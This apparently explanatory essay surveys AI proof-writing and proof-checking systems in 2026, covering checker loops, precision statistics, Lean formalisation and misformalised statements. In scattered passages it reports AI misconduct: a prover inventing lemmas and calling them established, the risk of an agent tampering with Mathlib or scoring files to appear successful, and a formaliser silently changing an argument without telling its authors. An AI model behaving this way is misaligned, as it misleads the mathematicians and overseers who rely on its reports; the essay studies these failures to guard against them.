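False proofs can also contain valuable ideas. The fifth problem that Acuaviva and Acuaviva gave to ChatGPT asks whether a certain space is "primary", which means that whenever it splits into two parts, at least one has the same structure as the whole. ChatGPT's proof was incomplete, but it had the right overall plan and most of the technical details. Acuaviva and Acuaviva reorganised it and worked out the arguments it had only indicated, and their finished version takes up about 50 pages.

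If a proof has probability p of being correct, a correct proof saves the reader V days, a failed one saves v days on average, and checking takes C days, then checking is worthwhile when pV + (1 − p)v > C. With p at 10%, V at ten days and C at 1.5 days, a failed attempt has to save the reader only a little over half a day.

Kontorovich's argument is weaker if deciding which papers to read doesn't require an expert. Tao suggests that journals could automatically flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they already check for plagiarism. He doesn't believe this could replace human referees.

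The Ramanujan Challenge suggests how much such triage could save. Sorani and colleagues had three AI models judge the 137 written proofs with the help of AI-generated summaries. On average, a model passed about 41 proofs, and the human evaluators had judged about 35 of those correct. An expert who read only those 41 would spend about 1.2C for each correct proof, compared with 2.5C for reading all 137, but would miss about 19 of the 54 correct proofs. A journal with too many submissions might accept that loss, but a mathematician who needs a particular lemma may find that the filter rejected its only correct proof.

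## AI checkers and systems that withhold doubtful proofs

The three models that sorted the Ramanujan Challenge proofs judged finished submissions. A proving system can also run a checker on its own drafts and use the result to decide whether to submit a proof, revise it or give up. Readers then see fewer false proofs, provided the checker catches most errors without rejecting too many sound proofs.

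### The write–criticise–revise loop

Most harnesses for research mathematics repeat much the same cycle:

1. A model reads the problem and writes a proof, or several proofs under different instructions.
2. A checker reads the problem and the proof, lists its objections and gives a verdict.
3. If the verdict is favourable, the harness accepts the proof or sends it to a stricter check.
4. If not, the writer gets the objections and revises the proof or tries another approach.
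5. The harness stops when it accepts a proof or reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

The designer also has to decide what the harness does if it reaches its limit without accepting a proof. It can return nothing, report a partial result, or return its best rejected attempt.

The checker usually works in a separate session from the one that wrote the proof. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe an open-source harness and the failures that led to its design. A session that had just written a proof tended to approve it. Moving the check to a new session with the same model helped only partly, because the model still missed subtle flaws in the kind of argument it tends to write. They then split the check into stages. QED first compares the theorem proved with the original problem word by word, looks up every citation, and maps which claims depend on which. It goes through the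 reasoning line by line only if all these steps succeed.

QED also makes the writer tag the hardest original steps and spell them out in full, which addresses the First Proof referees' complaint about detail in the wrong places. Two of its test problems needed both a lower and an upper bound, and without the tags, the writer worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper one.

### Turning repeated checks into a threshold

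A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so developers often run the check many times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an olympiad system built from NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the single-model tests, the model wrote 128 proofs of each problem and checked each proof up to 64 times. Each check scored the proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had fatal ones. The system discarded checks without a readable score and accepted a proof only if at least 60 checks remained and all gave it a 1. If no proof passed, the model revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds in all.

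Requiring full marks on every repeated check makes a lenient checker much stricter. Suppose a false proof has a 90% chance of getting full marks on each check. If the checks err independently, the proof passes all of them 19% of the time with 16 checks and only 0.2% of the time with 60. But a correct proof with a 99% chance of getting full marks on each check would pass all 60 only 55% of the time. And if the model never detects a particular error, a false proof containing it passes no matter how many times it is checked.

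For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team instead required full marks from all 16 checks of a proof, eight by each of two specially trained versions of the model. One version had learned from examples of proofs and checks, the other from rewards for good proofs. Moshkov and colleagues compared several rules on 300 proofs, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which were correct. Their reported percentages imply that the jury judged 123 of the 300 correct, and the precision in the last column is calculated using that count.

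| Checkers | Full marks needed | False proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Example-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| Example- and reward-trained | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Example- and reward-trained | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |
| Example- and reward-trained | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

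Accepting a proof despite two negative votes out of 16 cuts precision from 92% to 63%. These figures measure agreement with other AI models. The 300 proofs also included an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring ones, so the same rules would perform differently on other sets of proofs.

Rejecting 81% of correct proofs does less harm inside a loop than it would at a journal, because a correct proof that fails the vote usually stays among the candidates for revision. The mistake mostly just delays the search. Accepting a false proof is worse because the search then stops.

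At the olympiad, the panel accepted proofs of four of the six problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. On the other two, the system submitted its best rejected attempts, which earned one point each. Its total of 30 out of 42 was one point above the gold-medal cutoff. An olympiad does not deduct points for wrong answers, so the system had no reason to withhold a proof. It could still have used the panel's vote to decide when to abstain. In four test runs on 30 problems each, the jury gave accepted proofs an average of 6.6 points out of 7, and rejected proofs used as fallbacks an average of 3.0.

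### How Aletheia, ProofCouncil and Siege handle failure

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. It writes, verifies and corrects proofs in a loop. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it also searches the web to check theorems and avoid invented ones. Two versions of Aletheia attempted First Proof's February problems. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected ten of their proofs on which experts had reached a clear verdict. The experts accepted both versions' proofs of problems 2, 9 and 10, and one version's proof of problems 5, 7 and 8. They judged the other version's proof of problem 7 to be flawed.

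Six problems have at least one accepted proof. The collection has no Aletheia proof of problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. This is consistent with Aletheia having given no answer to them, but Sun doesn't explain why the proofs are missing. Nine correct proofs out of ten don't imply 90% precision, because Sun picked proofs whose status was clear.

The ProofCouncil system has an AI author and an AI critic, both of which used GPT-5.5 Pro in June (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the author revises the proof and judges whether it is complete. The author can also consult a "council" of models from three companies or request calculations, which in several cases found counterexamples to lemmas it had proposed. The critic keeps its memory of earlier drafts between rounds, but the system replaces the critic every three rounds. A problem counts as solved only if the author, the critic and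 a new critic with no memory of earlier drafts all approve the proof.

The fresh critic was useful on problem 10 of the June batch, where it rejected all seven successive versions that the regular critic accepted. The referees later judged the solution incomplete. On problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. On problem 3, it rejected every draft, including the one the referees passed. The rejection on problem 3 is less clearly a mistake, because the solution left most values of p below 1/3 undecided, and a critic checking for a complete answer could reasonably reject it.

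ProofCouncil nevertheless submitted its attempts at problems 3 and 10. Schmitt and colleagues list only two notable failures, which implies that the critic accepted the other five passing proofs. If so, withholding the two attempts would have left ProofCouncil with six claimed proofs, five of them correct. Its precision would have risen from 75% to 83%, but it would have solved one fewer problem. If a correct proof earns one point and a false proof loses λ points, withholding both attempts gives a higher score when λ is greater than 1.

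Anthropic's Siege withheld answers in October. First Proof lists it as a published "skill", a set of instructions for the model to follow. Two of the five proofs it submitted were not correct, so its decision to answer was a weak guarantee that a proof was correct.

The June prompt that Abouzaid and colleagues record for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by contrast, told the model not to return without a complete proof. ProofCouncil's author prompt also requires a complete and rigorous solution, but ProofCouncil separately requires the author to state whether the solution is ready. The author can therefore be pushed to keep trying without having to claim success. On problem 4, it reported that it had failed.

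### Seventeen out of seventeen

QED has the best record of any AI checker described here. An and colleagues tested it on 18 research projects from seven experts or groups of experts, who knew of no existing solution. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 for both writing and checking, QED produced 214 candidate proofs. Its checker accepted 17, and the experts confirmed all 17.

Seventeen proofs are a small sample. If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were false, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only an error rate among accepted proofs above about 16%. This calculation also assumes that the 17 results are independent. QED completely solved only five projects, one of them with a different model, so several of the accepted proofs probably concern the same project.

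An and colleagues describe their result as a false-positive rate of zero out of 17. Because the 17 are the accepted proofs, this is a precision of 100% in the terms used here. If all 197 rejected candidates were false, the 95% upper limit on QED's false-accept rate would be about 1.5%. Its precision could still be lower on harder problems, even at the same false-accept rate.

The number of correct proofs that QED rejected is unknown, because experts did not review the rejected candidates, but it could be large. If QED's checker were as strict as the 16-vote Nemotron panel, the 17 accepted proofs would be only 19% of the correct ones, and about 74 of the 197 rejected candidates would have been correct. An and colleagues had a good reason not to have the rejected candidates reviewed, since each one would have taken more of a volunteer expert's time.

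### Finding the errors that referees found

A checker can also reject a false proof for the wrong reason, which does little to help its author repair it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested whether AI checkers find the actual errors. In their method, a model rewrites a proof as small blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the results that the block relies on.

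One example comes from a false olympiad proof. An early proposition shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as though it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but not the lemma. The two statements may be pages apart in a long proof, but the block for the lemma puts them next to each other.

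To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues built FirstProofGradingBench from the June referee reports. They left out one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' complaints into a list of 24 distinct errors, each tied to a passage in the proof. A checker was credited with finding an error only if GPT-5.5 judged that it had identified the right passage and given the right reason.

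In a single run, the block method found 66% of the 24 errors, and 77% of the errors it reported were real. A model that checked the whole proof at once found 54%, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. The difference is only about three errors found, which is weak evidence at best that the block method finds more. Repeated runs raised the block method's share of errors found to 71% but hardly helped the whole-proof check.

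The 77% is precision over individual errors and doesn't directly measure how many accepted proofs are correct. A checker that finds only one of three fatal errors still has enough to reject the proof. However, one mistaken complaint could lead it to reject a correct proof, and three correct proofs are too few to show how often this happens. The 77% may also be too low, because it counts a complaint as wrong if no referee made it, and a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to list every other fault.

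Research papers seem much harder to check than competition answers. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps in 200 AI-written competition solutions. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and both methods still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs.

### Checking every step

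Sun took a stricter approach, in which a step fails unless the checker can justify it. The checker splits a proof into single deductions and tries to write out each one in more detail, separating what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources, and what is routine. Every outside theorem needs an exact statement and either a proof or a precise source. A step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" or "flawed". The checker re-examines any supposed flaw before rejecting the proof. It also rejects the proof after five consecutive attempts without progress.

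The test used 21 proofs from First Proof's February problems. Eleven were valid, and ten contained serious errors that experts had identified. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it located an actual error. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
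| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level checker | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The more elaborate step-level checker only ties with the sentence-by-sentence checker on total score, but the two make different mistakes. The step-level checker passed eight proofs, all correct, while the sentence-by-sentence checker passed ten, nine of them correct. A mathematician who loses more from a false proof than she gains from a correct one should prefer the step-level checker, if the difference is real. The test included only ten flawed proofs, so although the step-level checker caught them all, its true false-accept rate could be as high as 26%.

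The problems and expert comments had also been public for some time, so a model might have seen them. Sun discarded runs with First Proof in their logs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when prompted simply to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that it had already seen the material. The models in the table could also have seen it without leaving any sign in their logs. A fair comparison would need new proofs that experts had graded in private.

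### The Ramanujan Challenge pipeline

The Ramanujan Challenge compares AI verdicts with human ones on a larger set of submissions, from many different people. Sorani and colleagues built a pipeline to check written proofs submitted with supporting code. It first runs the code and records whether it works. One model call then summarises the written proof and lists possible problems, and another does the same for the code without seeing the proof. A third compares the two summaries. Finally, an AI grader grades the proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

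Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded the 137 written proofs with and without this pipeline, under matched spending limits. The table pools their verdicts and counts a proof as false unless the human evaluators called it correct.

| Written proofs | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 28.4% | 35.8% |
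| False proofs accepted | 12% | 8% |
| Precision of accepted proofs | 80% | 84% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Sorani and colleagues report wrongly accepted proofs as 7.1% and 4.9% of all verdicts, but the graders could make this mistake on only 83 of the 137 proofs.

The pipeline made the graders stricter without making them agree more often with the evaluators. Its 84% precision depends on the fairly high share of correct submissions, 39%. If only 5% had been correct, precision would have been about 30% with the same error rates.

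On supporting code, the pipeline raised agreement from 54.2% to 63.3%. Grading every piece of code as "partial" would have given agreement of at least 54.2%.

The human evaluators reviewed each proof in full, but they also read summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and paid special attention to the problems flagged there. If the summaries influenced their verdicts, the AI graders' agreement with those verdicts may be inflated.

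### When writer and checker miss the same error

A checker trained on similar material to the writer may accept the same bad arguments that the writer produces. In the Nemotron tests, for example, the 16-vote panel accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another lost one point for a minor formality. The last scored zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions of the model had checked that proof eight times each, and all 24 checks had given it full marks.

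Combining different models helps if their mistakes differ. The example-trained version alone accepted eight false proofs. Adding the reward-trained version's votes eliminated six of them, while adding the more lenient general release's votes eliminated only two.

Even models from different companies may overrate the same work. At the olympiad, both the Nemotron checkers and the outside jury gave the six submissions a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The extra points were all on the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI graders share a blind spot, though a two-point difference on two problems is weak evidence.

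ProofCouncil's failure on problem 8 shows how much a checker's verdict can depend on being given the answer. Schmitt and colleagues showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, and it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After it was given the human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions, and after it was given the referee reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. On an open problem, there is no human solution or referee report to give the checker, so only the first verdict would be available.

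Using the same model to write and check proofs can work, as it did in the runs that produced QED's 17 confirmed proofs. QED's separate sessions and specialised checks may have made up for the weaknesses that writer and checker shared, but An and colleagues didn't test the checker without those features on enough proofs to tell.

An AI checker can also misread the question in the same way as the system that wrote the proof. In ProofCouncil's trials on researchers' own problems, two of the outputs the researchers reviewed solved an easier version of the intended problem. QED's word-by-word comparison should catch changes to the statement, but it can't detect an unintended reading of a statement that was copied exactly. Schmitt and colleagues say that detecting this currently takes an expert who knows the intended meaning.

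### Searching until something passes

A loop that revises a proof until its checker accepts it may hide an error instead of fixing it, and the risk grows as the search goes on. The Nemotron test runs fit this pattern. Across three single-model runs and one combined run, the system accepted 84 proofs in the first five rounds, and the jury gave them an average of 6.8 points out of 7. In rounds six to eight, it accepted only eight more, which averaged 4.9. In three of the four runs, the last proof to pass scored 0, 1 or 3. Eight proofs is a small sample, and the problems that remain after five rounds are harder, so a lower share of correct candidates could explain some or all of the decline. Whatever the cause, a proof accepted after a long search deserves more suspicion than one accepted at once.

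Barkallah and colleagues mention a related failure that Dang and colleagues call a "Cognitive Well", in which the grader keeps missing the same basic mistake across a whole family of candidate proofs. The remedy in that work was to pull out the doubtful lemmas and check them in a new session.

ProofCouncil's fresh critic follows the same idea, and it worked on problem 10. But it had to be right seven times. If it had an independent 10% chance of accepting a flawed version each time, the chance of accepting at least one of the seven would have been 52%. A fresh critic is therefore a much weaker safeguard if the loop can call it repeatedly. A harness could limit how often it calls the final check and report how many versions failed before one passed.

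Moshkov and colleagues use a separate final stage that ranks the best proof from each version of the model, using 48 new checks under a different prompt. This stage selects which proof to submit but never withholds all of them. Because it uses the same three versions, it would probably have missed the symmetry error too.

### Strict checkers and unstated conventions

The three valid proofs that Sun's checker did not verify all relied on assumptions that specialists don't usually state. One was a proof of problem 7, about certain subgroups of Lie groups, which are groups of continuous symmetries. Experts assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the checker could not justify the step that relied on it.

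The other two were proofs of problem 10. Both divide by diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated condition allows to be zero. Specialists assume these entries are positive because they normally are in practice.

These objections are correct on a literal reading of the definitions. An author preparing a paper might welcome them, since a sentence stating the assumption would answer each one. But an automatic filter would discard a sound proof because of them, and a repair loop might spend hours fixing an argument that experts already accept.

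Making the checker confirm each flaw before rejecting a proof was meant to prevent this, but it still rejected these three proofs. More context helped in one case, problem 7, where the checker verified the proof when Sun also supplied a reference solution and the problem's original conditions. An open problem has no reference solution, though a mathematician could list the field's conventions along with the question. Sun suggests letting the checker refer such ambiguities to an expert, who would spend much less time on them than on refereeing the whole proof.

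Barkallah and colleagues let the user describe in words how strict the final verdict should be, and a separate model call determines which reported problems matter. A lenient description could let a proof pass despite an unstated convention, but it might also let through a real gap that the author has called standard.

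## Formal proofs and what they leave unchecked

An AI checker that reads written proofs has to decide how much an author may leave out. Lean's kernel requires every step, so the main risk is that the formal statement being proved does not match the intended problem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, the kind of label that programming languages attach to data, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Authors rarely write proof terms out in full. They write short commands called tactics, which Lean uses to build the term. The kernel then works out the term's type and accepts the term only if its type matches the statement.

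Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in the MIT lecture notes *Lean* that this suits AI-assisted mathematics because the small kernel needs to be trustworthy but the proof terms do not. If a model guesses wrong or misremembers, the kernel rejects the resulting term. A Lean proof that cites a theorem from Mathlib links to a proof that the kernel can check, so citing an invented "Proposition 9.1" would cause an error.

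Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. Authors use it to postpone steps, and a proof is finished only when no `sorry` remains.

### How a slip makes a hard problem easy

The Erdős–Straus conjecture is the claim that, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean, it can look like this:

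```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, ℚ for the fractions, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and".

Suppose the author forgets the condition `2 ≤ n`. At n = 1 the left side is 4, but three unit fractions add up to at most 3. The formal statement is then false, and a system could disprove it in a few lines without disproving the Erdős–Straus conjecture.

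Leaving out `: ℚ` is worse. Lean would then divide natural numbers and round down, so 1/2 becomes 0, as does 4/n whenever n is above 4. Choosing x = y = z = 2 then gives 0 = 0, and the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem named `erdos_straus` would not state the Erdős–Straus conjecture.

A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, whose maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations:

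| Source of the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The translation misrepresented or omitted part of the source | 140 | 48% |
| Lean's types or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 | 35% |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | 8% |
| The literature had misreported the problem | 15 | 5% |
| The translator misunderstood Lean's syntax | 9 | 3% |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | 0.3% |

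About 87% of the errors arose in translation, but 39 would have remained even with perfect translation. One involved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two fairly large sets of whole numbers up to N must contain a pair, one from each set, whose sum is composite. Green was asking about sufficiently large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1. At N = 1 both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the formal statement was false for a reason unrelated to Green's question.

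### What a person still has to check

A formal theorem may be only a few lines long, but its meaning also depends on every definition it uses. An early entry in the Formal Conjectures collection defined groups of "polynomial growth" by requiring a count to stay below C·nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0 this bound is zero for any positive d, while the count is at least one, so the definition excluded groups that should qualify. This error would not be visible in the statement of a theorem about such groups.

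Software can check for unfinished steps and added axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add the theorem they are supposed to prove as an axiom. Careful testers allow only Lean's three standard axioms. They also ban `native_decide`, a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes a tool called Comparator that enforces a list of permitted axioms, checks that the submitted theorem matches the target, and can run the proof through a second kernel.

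These precautions matter more when an AI agent with access to its own computer writes the proof. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a test that separates the agent from the software that compiles and scores its proof. An agent could otherwise tamper with Mathlib or the statement file and appear to succeed.

No software can decide whether the theorem is important or new, or whether its proof teaches anybody anything.

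### Google DeepMind's search

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large test of this approach on open problems. In the system it describes, AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit a Lean file and respond to the compiler's error messages. The system can also call AlphaProof, a specialised Lean prover.

The system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and solved nine, or 2.5%. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main problem, and one of those variants was not posed by Erdős.

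Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the unsuccessful attempts on the other 344 statements, which Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge were a significant investment. A much simpler agent later solved the same nine problems, but at greater cost on the harder ones.

Two of the nine had faulty formal statements at first. Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) both use the word "density", which was formalized in Lean as natural density, the long-run share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share has no limit, so a proof can rely on the missing limit without answering the intended question. After the system proved the faulty versions, the maintainers changed "density" to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other. The system then solved both corrected versions.

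A checker may need to ask the person who posed a problem which version they intended. For one problem on Green's list, the system solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked.

The failed attempts contained the same faults as First Proof's rejected solutions. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target, even though its prompt warned against this. It also left some lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results when it had invented them. In Lean, each of these lemmas had a `sorry` in place of a proof, so the attempt could not pass as finished.

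### OEIS Open

The same team also tested AlphaProof Nexus on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. From 2,649 open conjectures, Google's Gemini selected 500 as interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. The team excluded eight for technical reasons. To guard against bad translations, AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. The system proved 44 of the 492 conjectures, counting only those that a manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven.

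Adamczewski turned the 492 statements into a benchmark called OEIS Open, which accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. With simple tools and up to $50 per conjecture, ordinary language models did much better than AlphaProof Nexus:

| System | Resolved | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
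| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | about $10 |

These averages include only the successful attempts. If each of Opus's 345 failures used its full $50, the average cost is about $127 per resolved conjecture, still much cheaper than a day of an expert's time. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%.

Some of the successes were disproofs. Zhi-Wei Sun had conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as a particular kind of sum of two counts of primes. A model disproved this by proving that 51,156 has the same property, a counterexample too large to find by checking small examples by hand.

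The two checkers also gave different results for a few submissions. Adamczewski's original checker, SafeVerify, accepted 147 of Opus's submissions. Comparator rejected five of these because their formal statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two others on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so its total was 144. Adamczewski did not otherwise review the statements and thinks at least some are probably misformalised.

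### A few bad statements among many attempts

Formal Conjectures audited 100 statements from an early version of its collection and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. Of those three, at most two had a trivial proof.

Even if only 2% of statements are trivial by mistake, they can account for a large share of the accepted proofs when the other statements are hard. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 statements and solves all 20 of the mistakenly trivial ones. If it also solves 3% of the other 980, it produces about 49 accepted proofs, and only 29 of them (60%) settle the intended problem. If it solves 30% of the other statements, that share rises to 94%.

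Faulty formal statements create the same base-rate problem as a lenient checker. The effect is most serious for famous problems, where true successes are rare. Accepting disproofs increases the risk, because an error that makes a statement false also gives the system an easy disproof, which counts as a success. But an expert has to review only the statements that a system has solved, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did.

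### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems where, by its account, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. They include a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which answers a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can be packed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to an internal version of Astra. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the arguments.

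OpenAI puts the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000 in total. This doesn't include the work of preparing the manuscripts. The developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it tried without success.

A proof can avoid a `sorry` by adding an axiom, so the absence of any `sorry` in the published code is not quite enough to show that every step was fully verified, although Quartz (2026) took it that way. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an outside look at the code, found no added axioms or use of `native_decide` either, and found that OpenAI had set up the files for Comparator. It also stressed that a human reader still has to judge whether the statements are faithful. Because the ten results span fields as different as group theory and quantum computing, judging them all requires several readers.

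The manuscripts had faults that Lean does not check for. Scientific American reports that many experts who read the nearly 250 pages grew frustrated, and that the model seemed to lag far behind humans in academic rigour.

Because the same model produced the arguments and the Lean code, it could have misread a question in the same way both times. Using a formal statement that someone else wrote before the proof existed removes much of this risk. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used the existing statement from Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation and imports. Other people's proofs of two more major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, also matched statements already in the collection. An older statement can still be wrong, but its author could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

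### High precision, lower coverage

If the software checks described above work, a system's precision relative to the formal statements is close to 100%. Its precision relative to the intended problems equals the share of solved statements that faithfully express those problems. However, the system cannot claim a theorem that it proved correctly in prose but failed to translate into a formal proof.

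Results on theorems that people have already proved give some idea of how much coverage is lost by accepting only formal proofs. In the 100-statement set that the Formal Conjectures team audited, half the statements are solved research problems, and the rest are textbook results and simpler supporting facts. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% in a single attempt and 68%, the highest score, when it could use Lean's feedback. Four of the statements were unprovable as written, but it also failed to prove at least a quarter of the set for other reasons. A mathematician who relied only on its Lean proofs would have seen no false proofs, but would have had no proof of many statements known to be true.

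Astra solved only 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems, probably because they are much harder than the conjectures in OEIS Open, from which Gemini had left out famous problems. The Lean requirement does not explain the low score by itself, because OEIS Open also requires Lean, and the best models resolved more than 40% of its 100-conjecture subset on a smaller budget.

Coverage also depends on the field. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is mature. In Formal Conjectures, 4,689 statements carry a number theory label and only 180 an algebraic geometry label. The project has had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems mostly avoids this work because its problems need at most about a page of definitions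 beyond Mathlib.

### Translating a written proof afterwards

A system can also find a proof in prose and translate it into Lean later. The ALEXANDRIA project concluded in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) that formalising a mathematical article still took a lot of effort. AI has since made formalisation much faster. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

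Formal proofs can be long. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. *The exponent $3/4$ for the exceptional sets of the equations $K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z$* (2026), a paper on the Erdős–Straus conjecture and similar equations, comes with 25,504 lines. The main statements are in a separate file of 122 lines, so a reader can concentrate on those and the definitions behind them. The paper also lists a few places where the formal statements differ from the text, none of which changes a conclusion.

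Successfully formalising a proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) gives an example. ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, formalised it in Lean. The authors noticed afterwards that the draft was wrong because it relied on a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but did not. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

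Aristotle had repaired the proof without alerting the authors, who could easily have published the faulty version with a valid Lean certificate. This one case doesn't show how often translation exposes gaps. Testers could measure that by having the translating system record every change it makes to the argument.

A failed translation is even harder to interpret. The written proof may be wrong, or the system may have lacked a definition, run out of money or been unable to express a sound argument in Lean.

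### Should AI systems have to supply formal proofs?

The main argument for requiring formal proofs is that experts are scarce. Suppose a specialist needs a quarter of a day to check a formal statement and its definitions, and 90% of the solved statements are faithful. She would spend about 0.28 days per usable theorem, compared with 3.4 person-days per correct proof at the precision of First Proof's June systems. Later results can also build on formal ones without accumulating logical errors, although a bad definition would still carry over into them.

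Incomplete formal proofs are also useful. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that mathematicians could concentrate on the unresolved steps of a partial Lean proof without rechecking the rest. The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study has asked that AI-generated results come with formal proofs as far as possible. OpenAI's October release only partly met this request.

Cost is becoming a weaker objection to requiring formal proofs, at least for large companies. A system that can spend 88 hours finding a proof can usually spend 17 more translating it. But cost may still be an obstacle for a mathematician with a small budget, or in a field where someone first has to build the definitions. A strict requirement would favour number theory and combinatorics over fields with less support in Mathlib, however good the work in those fields is.

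AI may help the libraries catch up. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics with at least about 200 entries. But an archive of separate results does not replace a shared library, because if two projects define the same object differently, somebody has to prove that the definitions agree before either project can use the other's theorems.

The more lasting objection is that formal proofs are hard to read. Tens of thousands of lines of Lean can convince a mathematician that a theorem is true without showing her why, and she may need the idea behind the proof more than the theorem itself. The Aristotle case also shows that a readable text and a valid Lean proof can describe different arguments.

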